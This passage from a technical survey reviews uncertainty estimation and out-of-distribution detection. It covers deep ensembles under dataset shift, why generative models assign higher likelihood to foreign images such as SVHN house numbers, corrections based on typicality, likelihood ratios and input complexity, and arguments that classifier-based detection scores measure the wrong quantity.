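The two-weight model from the previous section, trained on the single input (1, 0), is a small example. Its second weight has no effect on the output for that input, so the data contain no information about that weight, and training leaves it at its random starting value. Separately trained copies therefore agree at (1, 0) but differ on inputs where the second weight affects the output.

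A deep network's training loss has many separate valleys in the space of its millions of weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated whether networks in different valleys compute different functions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 from several random starts and counted the test images on which two networks gave different labels. Snapshots from late in one training run mostly agreed. Networks from different starts were about equally accurate but disagreed much more often, and their weight vectors were nearly at right angles.

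They then sampled networks near a single trained one by using dropout, by drawing from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to its recent weights, and by moving along random directions. The samples could lie far from the original in weight space and still compute almost the same function. Those that differed more lost too much accuracy for the diversity they gained. The advantage of training from new random weights was larger with harder datasets and stronger networks.

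Fort and colleagues measured how much CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on house numbers, which the networks had never seen, using a divergence closely related to mutual information. The divergence was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.034 for the simpler of the two bell curves. Averaging near-copies of an overconfident network can't correct it, which plausibly explains why dropout gives confident answers on unknown classes. The random starting weights mattered more than the random order of the data.

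### Seven methods under increasing shift

By 2019 researchers had many methods to choose from, but had mostly tested them on data like the training data or on completely foreign data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, filled the gap between the two with a large benchmark from Google. They compared:

- a plain network with its maximum softmax probability
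- the same network after temperature scaling on unshifted held-out data
- Monte Carlo dropout
- an ensemble of ten networks
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight
- dropout in the last layer only
- variational inference in the last layer only

They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images at five intensities each, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. They rotated handwritten digits and moved them across the image by increasing amounts. They tested a text classifier trained on ten newsgroups on posts from ten others, and then on sentences from an unrelated collection. For a model that predicts ad clicks, trained on data from a set of 37 million examples, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

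The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE), in per cent, across the 80 distorted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 |
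| Variational inference | 2.9 / 6.4 / 18.7 | no result |
| Dropout, last layer | 6.9 / 13.6 / 29.2 | 3.4 / 7.1 / 12.3 |
| Variational, last layer | 5.8 / 13.5 / 27.5 | 6.5 / 10.6 / 14.8 |

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the distortion increased. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not predict good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling is the clearest example. On CIFAR-10, its error is lower than the ensemble's in the first number but far higher in the third.

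In temperature scaling, the temperature stays at the value the designer chose on sharp images, however blurred the new input is. An ensemble's confidence can fall further, because blur may make its members disagree.

Ensembles were also the most accurate method under distortion. Their median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.667, compared with 0.733 for the plain network. Dropout scored 0.754, worse than the plain network, although its calibration was better.

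The ranking was less consistent on the other datasets. On digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but was the best method under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet or on the text network, and it did very badly on the advertising data. They warn that rankings on digits don't carry over to other data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling had a worse median Brier score than no correction (0.391 against 0.385). The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366, but its median ECE of 10.0% was no better than the plain network's 9.7%. Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the entries were random.

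A final test used DNA sequences from ten known and sixty unknown classes of bacteria. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. That accuracy is a better guide to how far users could rely on these methods than the ensemble's ranking.

### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right, and averages over several only while the data leave it unclear which. An ensemble combines models, which can help when none of them is right. Suppose one model gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin is in fact fair. After 505 heads and 495 tails, Bayes' rule favours the first model by $4^{10}$, about a million to one. The Bayesian average therefore predicts about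 80% heads, while a plain average of the two models predicts 50%.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, accept this contrast for some ensembles but not for deep ones. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training objective, so with enough data they would all converge to the same function, as a Bayesian average would. They also argue that Bayesian inference aims for an accurate averaged prediction, which doesn't require a faithful sample of the posterior. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function add little to the average, so using one network from each of several valleys can improve it more than characterizing a single valley precisely.

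They tested this on a small regression problem where 200 long sampling runs gave a nearly exact Bayesian prediction. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that prediction, and adding networks brought it closer. Variational inference was far too confident between clusters of data, and drawing more samples did not help. Their method, MultiSWAG, fits a bell curve around each member of an ensemble and samples networks from all the curves. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images it clearly beat ordinary ensembles for the same training time, but it must run many more networks for each prediction.

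If Wilson and Izmailov are right, the results of Ovadia and colleagues are evidence against particular approximations to the posterior, not against Bayesian inference, and better approximations are worth pursuing. Whether they are right also affects how a user can interpret disagreement among the ensemble's members. In the two-weight model, this disagreement exactly equals the posterior spread if the measurement has no noise and the starting values follow the prior. Designers of real networks choose starting weights to make training easy, not to express their beliefs, so for those networks the match is at best approximate.

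Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found a specific mismatch. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which makes an ensemble's uncertainty split exactly:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{Var}[p]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U(p)]}_{\text{average member's uncertainty}}$$

For two members that predict 90/10 and 10/90, total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' average uncertainty. At the same average uncertainty, members disagreed barely more on shifted images than on familiar ones, whereas a larger gap would be expected if disagreement measured unfamiliarity. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but only because the individual networks were less certain there. Exact Bayesian inference did show the extra disagreement in a case where the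 researchers could compute it. They conclude that nobody should treat the members as true posterior samples, and they advise caution in using an ensemble to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They leave open whether the members' average prediction still approximates the Bayesian one.

### One larger network instead

Abe and colleagues then asked whether a single larger network could replace the ensemble. An ensemble of four standard networks and one wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Both also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

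They also compared ensembles with 137 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 78 ImageNet classifiers. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same trend. An ensemble is more accurate under shift than its members, but no more accurate than its performance on familiar data would predict. Mixing different architectures did not change this.

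This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that doubling the number of filters in their plain and dropout networks brought no gain under medium or strong distortion. But Abe and colleagues claim only that a well-chosen larger network can match an ensemble. They accept that finding one isn't always easy, and still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a given network. The shifted images Abe and colleagues used all show known classes, so their result is strong evidence against a special benefit of ensembles under covariate shift, but weaker evidence about foreign objects such as the letters and house numbers of the earlier tests.

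### Cost and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the storage of a single network and ten times the computation, in both training and use. Dropout also needs many passes per prediction, but stores only one network. The 2024 paper *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* is one of several attempts to reduce these requirements. It repeats the advice to use about five members, since more than ten add little. Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that five gave most of the benefit, although scores still improved slightly up to 50.

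Most substitutes for a full ensemble share weights between members. In BatchEnsemble (2020), all members share one table of weights per layer, and each member rescales the table's rows and columns. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, a new member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Snapshot ensembles (2017) save several networks from one training run by repeatedly raising and lowering the step size. Fort and colleagues tested a sampler with a similar cycle and found that its networks differed less than independently trained ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had suggested distillation, which trains one small network to imitate the ensemble.

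Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the gold standard. In their comparison, only separately trained full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates. They also rate some single-pass methods that measure distance in feature space among the best at OOD detection. Those ratings are qualitative, and the plain Mahalanobis score's poor results on ImageNet-1K are a reason not to rely on the ratings too heavily.

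The cost problem is much worse for large language models, since few developers could afford to train one five times just to get an error estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss uncertainty in such models only briefly, as an emerging area alongside the methods they compare. An obvious way to save money is to share one large model and duplicate only its final layers. Ovadia and colleagues found that methods with randomness only in the last layer often did no better than a plain network under shift, though they did not test last-layer ensembles. An even cheaper method is to sample several answers from one model and check whether they agree. But the answers all come from the same weights, so they will also agree when the model makes the same mistake every time.

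## Why generative models can rate foreign data as more likely

The detectors described so far all start from a classifier, and a classifier may discard most of its input. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel. It would be confident about any image whose first pixel resembled those in the training data.

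A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, so for images it has to account for every pixel. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using such a model as a filter. The designer trains it on the classifier's training inputs, and the system declines to answer when a new input's likelihood (the probability or density the model assigns to it) is too low. This needs neither labels nor examples of outliers. For a long time researchers could not model images well enough to test the filter on them. By 2018 they could, and it failed to tell apart images that no person would confuse.

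### Photographs and house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds of generative model. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts the pixels in a fixed order, each from the ones before it, and adds up the log probabilities:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. Its likelihood can only be approximated. A normalising flow, such as Glow, passes the image through a series of reversible steps $f$ and turns it into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length, which should follow a simple bell curve. Its likelihood is exact:

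$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. If $x$ is a single number and $f$ doubles it, $f$ maps each interval of $x$ to an interval of $z$ twice as wide. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$.

Researchers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. It is also roughly the space per value that a compressor built on the model would need, so a lower figure means a more likely image. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The averages were:

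| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training set | 3.39 | 2.90 |
| Its own test set | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| Foreign test set | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
| A single constant shade | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.69 |

A colour image of this size has 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per value between photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. The model gives a typical house-number image a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph from its own test set.

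PixelCNN and a VAE failed on the same two pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a modestly higher one. With the datasets swapped, the models behaved as Bishop's proposal requires: a Glow trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower likelihood, and one trained on digits gave clothing a lower likelihood. In the CIFAR-10 model, the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

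Reversing the rule to flag the most likely inputs does not work either. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used the likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as a detector. Its AUROC was 8% for house numbers, 61% for traffic signs and 100% for random noise, so a reversed detector would catch the house numbers but accept the noise.

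The house-number dataset also has a mismatch between its official training and test sets. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, compared random samples from the two sets using a standard measure of the distance between collections of images. Two samples of training images were 3.3 apart, but training and test images were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. The SVHN test set seems to contain the same sort of images as the training set, but with a larger share of easy ones. This makes little difference to classifiers, which may be why nobody had noticed, but a diffusion model and a VAE trained on the training set gave the test set a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues used the test set, so the extra easy images may have widened the likelihood gap they found, but they can't explain the same failure with digits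 and clothing.

### The same average with less variation

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, so that the volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still had a higher likelihood than photographs. They ran this test because the volume term had seemed responsible. It had been much higher for house numbers than for photographs, while the other term was slightly lower, as it should be.

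This simpler model allowed them to work out why. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training images and $q$ that of the foreign ones, and suppose both have the same mean $x_0$. They approximated $\log p(x)$ around $x_0$ by a quadratic. The constant and linear terms cancel when the two averages are subtracted, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

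Here $\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)$ is the curvature of the log density, and the two $\Sigma$ are the covariance matrices of the data. For the constant-volume flow, if the pixels are also treated as uncorrelated, the right-hand side becomes

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \alpha_c^2\,\big(V_{q,c} - V_{p^*,c}\big)$$

where $c$ runs over the three colour channels, $V$ is a channel's variance summed over all pixel positions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the bell curve for $z$, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the learned weights. The three sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for photographs. The difference in favour of house numbers is therefore

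$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)$$

The weights enter only as squares, so this can't be negative, whatever the model learns. The paper says SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two have roughly the same mean but SVHN varies less around it.

The same thing happens with a single number. The log density of a standard bell curve is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. Without the constant, the average log density is −0.5 for data drawn from the curve, which have a variance of 1. For foreign data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25, the average is higher, at −0.125. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to 1,152 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density).

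This account explains the asymmetry, since photographs vary more than house numbers, and why averaging five models changed so little. It also correctly predicts that fading images towards mid-grey raises their likelihood. But the approximation is crude, because a quadratic is accurate only near $x_0$, and at some pixels the two datasets' means differ by nearly 38 of the 256 brightness levels. The derivation also doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or the VAE, which all fail in tests as well.

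### Where the samples are

In high dimensions, the region where density is highest can hold almost none of the probability. For example, a standard normal distribution over 3,072 independent values has log density $-\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ at $x$, plus a constant, so its density is highest at the centre. The squared distance of a random sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072. The distance is therefore close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The log density at the centre is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, but a sample has almost no chance of landing near the centre.

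This happens because the amount of space at distance $r$ from the centre grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$. Going from a distance of 27.7 to 55.4 lowers the log density by 1,152 nats but multiplies the available space by $2^{3071}$, a gain of 2,129 nats. Coin tosses are similar. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect that it came from a different coin.

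Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers are like the centre of the bell curve. It counts in favour of this idea that models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate anything resembling a house number. A distribution's typical set consists of the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy $H$. For the bell curve, this is a thin shell at a distance of about 55.4. The test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and flags it if

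$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \varepsilon$$

An input can therefore be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. $H$ was estimated from the training images, and $\varepsilon$ was set so that about 99% of random batches of familiar images would pass the test.

With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar batches. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two and 74% of batches of 25. The test did worse on two other pairs of datasets. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave notMNIST letters almost the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches even at 25 images each. A Glow trained on faces gave faces and CIFAR photographs nearly the same likelihoods. When likelihoods overlap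 this much, no threshold on them can separate the datasets, whether it flags low values, high values or both. The test also needs batches, but a deployed system often has to judge one input at a time.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between the typical set and the region of high density. They take the success of their outlier test as a sign that the failure of likelihood tests doesn't necessarily mean a generative model is badly fitted.

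### A repair that did not replicate

Choi and colleagues, who had found the house-number failure independently, scored each input with an ensemble of five generative models. Their score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), subtracts the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from the average:

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

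If three models give an image −99, −100 and −101, its score is −100.7. If they give another image −90, −100 and −110, the average is still −100, but the score is −166.7. The idea is that models should disagree more about inputs unlike their training data, as classifiers in an ensemble do.

With Glows trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC for house numbers from 7.5% to 100%, and for celebrity faces from 75.6% to 99.7%. The result puzzled Choi and colleagues because on a simple bell curve WAIC is highest at the centre, like the likelihood, and so should fail in the same way. A score that measured distance from the shell of radius 55.4, where theory places familiar images, reached only 74.4% on house numbers and 22.9% on faces. Part of the trouble was that Glow mapped all three datasets to shells with average radii between 42 and 54, so even CIFAR-10 images fell off the predicted shell.

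Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the WAIC result with five Glows and could not. House numbers had scores that overlapped with those of photographs or were higher. The researchers tested whether two differences in training procedure explained the discrepancy, and neither did. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used WAIC as a baseline with models trained on images of clothing and got an AUROC of 22% for digits, still far worse than guessing. WAIC may work for some models, but a designer could not know in advance which ones.

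### Subtracting what all images share

Ren and colleagues traced the failure to the background. In a model trained on clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Digits are thinner than shirts, so they leave more black, and black pixels are easy to predict. The remedy is to train a second model that knows only about such general features. It has the same architecture, but its training images have a random 10% to 20% or so of their pixels replaced, which destroys the objects and leaves the overall statistics mostly intact. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

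$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. Suppose a picture of a shirt has 600 black pixels and 184 others, and a digit has 680 and 104. Both models give every black pixel a log probability of −0.01. The background model gives every other pixel −3. The ordinary model gives −2 to the pixels of the shirt, which it has learned to expect, and −3 to those of the digit. The shirt's log-likelihood is −374 and the digit's is −319, so the digit looks more familiar. But the likelihood ratio is 184 for the shirt and 0 for the digit.

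The AUROC for digits rose from 8.9% to 99.4%, and for house numbers against photographs from 9.5% to 93.0%. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other OOD data, such as notMNIST letters. This is a milder version of ODIN's tuning problem, since the final test used different OOD data.

Their main interest was in bacteria. A blood test that identifies bacteria from DNA will be used on many species that nobody has catalogued, so they built the DNA benchmark that Ovadia and colleagues also used. Its known classes were discovered before 2011 and its unknown ones after 2016. Their model predicts each DNA letter from the letters before it, as a language model does with text. Its likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 62.6%. The ratio raised this to 75.5%, better than an ensemble of 20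 classifiers (69.5%) or maximum softmax probability (63.4%), but still far below the scores on images. New classes that were genetically close to the known ones were generally harder to detect.

Serrà and colleagues blamed complexity more generally. They took random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until the image was one flat colour, and the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step. Across a dozen datasets, likelihood under such models had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the size of the compressed image file. Their score subtracts that size, $L(x)$, from the model's own cost, both in bits per dimension:

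$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high score marks an input as foreign. Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits for a house number and 3.5 for a photograph, and an ordinary image compressor needs 2.5 and 4.5. The scores are −0.1 and −1.0, so the house number now counts as the more foreign of the two. A file of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, which makes this a likelihood ratio too, with the compressor as a ready-made background model that needs no training or tuning. The AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 were, in per cent:

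| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| House numbers | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |

The correction works very well on the simple images that first raised the concern. On photographs of other objects, which are about as complex as the training images, it helps less and in one case makes detection worse. For comparison, an ordinary classifier's MSP reached 88.0% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5. Unlike a generative model, a classifier learns from labels which differences between images matter.

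Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood that comes from the low-noise steps. Its corrected likelihood ratio performed comparably to the best detectors based on other generative models.

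Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause in the flow's architecture. Each of a flow's main layers leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the other half. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a layer can raise the likelihood by learning how pixels relate to their neighbours, and those relationships hold in almost any image. They showed that flows learn these local correlations, along with transformations not specific to the training images. Detection improved when they redesigned the layers to favour the content of the images. They warn that the properties that let a flow generate sharp pictures can make it a worse detector.

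*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) attributes the problem partly to the single bell curve that VAEs and flows use for $z$, since real datasets may form several clusters. Replacing the single curve with a mixture of curves lowered the likelihood of the foreign images for both digits and house numbers.

### Whether a perfect model would also fail

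Most of these repairs treat the likelihood as distorted. Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020 that even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection, because a density depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a familiar quantity $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. The density at 0.9 is then nine times the density at 0.1. If an engineer records $x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere. If she records $x^4$, the density is 50 where $x$ is 0.1 and 0.62 where $x$ is 0.9, so the ranking is reversed. The data and their probabilities are the same in all three cases. The way an image file encodes brightness is just as arbitrary, and no encoding makes the density equal to the probability that an input is foreign. A ratio of two densities at the same point avoids the scale problem, since a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor, but it requires choosing a second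 model.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath replied in 2021 that errors in the model are the more plausible cause. The typical-set explanation assumes that the foreign inputs lie where the true density of the familiar data is high. But house numbers hardly ever appear among photographs of frogs and trucks. If their true density there is zero, a perfect model would assign them zero density in any units. They also showed that a very small error in the model is enough to ruin detection.

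The figures for Glow illustrate how small the error in probability can be. Suppose a model is right about CIFAR-10 except that it assigns a millionth of its probability to house numbers. This lowers the log-likelihood of each photograph by about a millionth of a nat, far too little for training to correct. A Glow trained on house numbers needs 2.06 bits per dimension for them, while one trained on CIFAR-10 needs 3.46 for test photographs, a difference of about 4,300 bits per image. Reducing the density of house numbers by a factor of a million offsets only 20 of those bits. House numbers would still have a far higher density than photographs, although the model would generate one only once in a million samples. On this view, a tiny error in probability can be a huge error in density, but the model must still make an error.

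In 2024 Kamkari and colleagues gave this gap a geometric explanation. Simple images can vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so the model concentrates density around them in a region that is extremely thin in most directions. If a region is 0.01 wide in 1,000 directions, its volume shrinks by a factor of $10^{2000}$. Even if its density is $10^{1000}$ times higher than elsewhere, it contains almost no probability, so the model will almost never generate anything from it. Kamkari and colleagues use the trained model itself to estimate an input's local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it can vary. Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high and its dimension is low. It works with flows and diffusion models, and they reported that it matched or outperformed other detectors built on the same models. The geometric explanation may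 also account for why subtracting the size of a compressed file helps, since an image with few ways to vary usually compresses well.

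## What detection scores measure and what they miss

Detectors built on classifiers tend to fail on different inputs from those built on generative models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) traces both kinds of failure to measuring the wrong quantity. The aim is to estimate the probability that an input came from a source other than the training data. But maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how clearly one known label fits, Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the network's features are, and likelihood measures how much density a model puts on the input. These methods work to some extent because the quantities they measure often change when an input is foreign. If the paper is right, refining the formulas will not remove the remaining errors.

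### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its known classes. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't need to detect fur, so it may give a dog the same features as a truck. If it does, no distance measure based on those features can separate the dog from the truck. The network's confidence can't separate them either, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

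Sometimes an out-of-distribution input's features differ from those of the training data, but in a direction to which the detector gives little weight. The features that distinguish a teapot from the training data may be useless for distinguishing a tropical fish. The Mahalanobis score weights features by how much they vary in the training data, because the designer has no out-of-distribution examples to use in choosing the weights.

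A classifier's confidence also falls for reasons other than an input being out-of-distribution. A photograph of a cat next to a dog may come from the same source as the training data, but a good classifier should split its probability between the two labels. A confidence threshold strict enough to catch most out-of-distribution inputs will also reject such photographs.

### Tests on trained networks

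Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks. Networks with two or three classes are an extreme case, since a network with a thousand classes has to learn many more features.

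Li and colleagues tested how well the features of ImageNet classifiers can distinguish ImageNet images from OOD ones. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both ImageNet and an OOD set, then tested it on new examples. No real detector has such labelled data. The oracle still made errors on the harder sets, such as ImageNet-OOD, which consists of images from a larger ImageNet collection that show none of the 1,000 known classes. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the same features. This slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries and a more flexible oracle might do better.

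Keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD set raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over ten percentage points on average. But for one network, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on two other sets, one of textures and one of wildlife photographs, so choosing the right directions requires data that the designer doesn't have.

Confidence scores did no better. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and the same three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning that about two thirds of the OOD images were accepted as in-distribution. Three related scores also had average FPR95s over 60%. When several labels applied to the in-distribution images, the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Every confidence-type score performed near chance on striped textures.

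A test on language is harder to interpret. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. On sentence pairs from image captions, the four scores had FPR95s of 95% to 96%, close to the 95% that random guessing would give. But these pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of them correctly, and it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

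Most of these cases are difficult by design, and detectors do much better on far-OOD inputs, as the OpenOOD v1.5 results showed. Some reported failures also come from flaws in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The test treated memos as out-of-distribution, but they had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After retraining without memos, its AUROC was 91.1%. Balachandran presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since a better test procedure removes this kind of error but not the kind they describe.

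### Repairs and their limits

Combining scores is the easiest fix. Li and colleagues added MSP to the Mahalanobis score, which helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets. If in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have the same features, both scores fail.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's weights, so it shrinks as training data accumulate, even though out-of-distribution inputs remain just as unfamiliar. This is an objection to Bayesian methods and ensembles, which seem more promising because epistemic uncertainty should be high on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted an approximate Bayesian last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

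A model with one weight shows how this happens. Suppose the weight multiplies a feature that has a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero in training, and that the noise and the prior on the weight both have a standard deviation of 1. After $n$ examples, the weight's posterior variance is about $1/(1+0.01n)$. For a foreign input with a value of 5 on this feature, the spread of the prediction falls from 3.5 after 100 examples to 0.5 after 10,000, even though the input is no more familiar. If the feature is always exactly zero in training, as in the earlier two-weight model, the spread stays at 5. The objection therefore applies only to inputs that differ from the training data in ways that the training data also vary, if only slightly.

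A more direct fix is to add a class called "other" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the known classes. Training on only two kinds of outlier makes this a harsh test, but the limitation is real. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* reports that detectors trained on labelled OOD data tend to beat the alternatives but need complete and relevant examples.

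Outlier exposure can make a network less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize, which detection benchmarks do not measure. In a test with CIFAR-10 by Li and colleagues, it improved the detection of most kinds of unknown object, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and by over 10% on shifted images of the known classes. A network trained to be unsure about most unfamiliar pictures may also misjudge a familiar object that looks a little different. Li and colleagues included outliers throughout training, so the short extra round that Hendrycks and colleagues used might reduce accuracy less.

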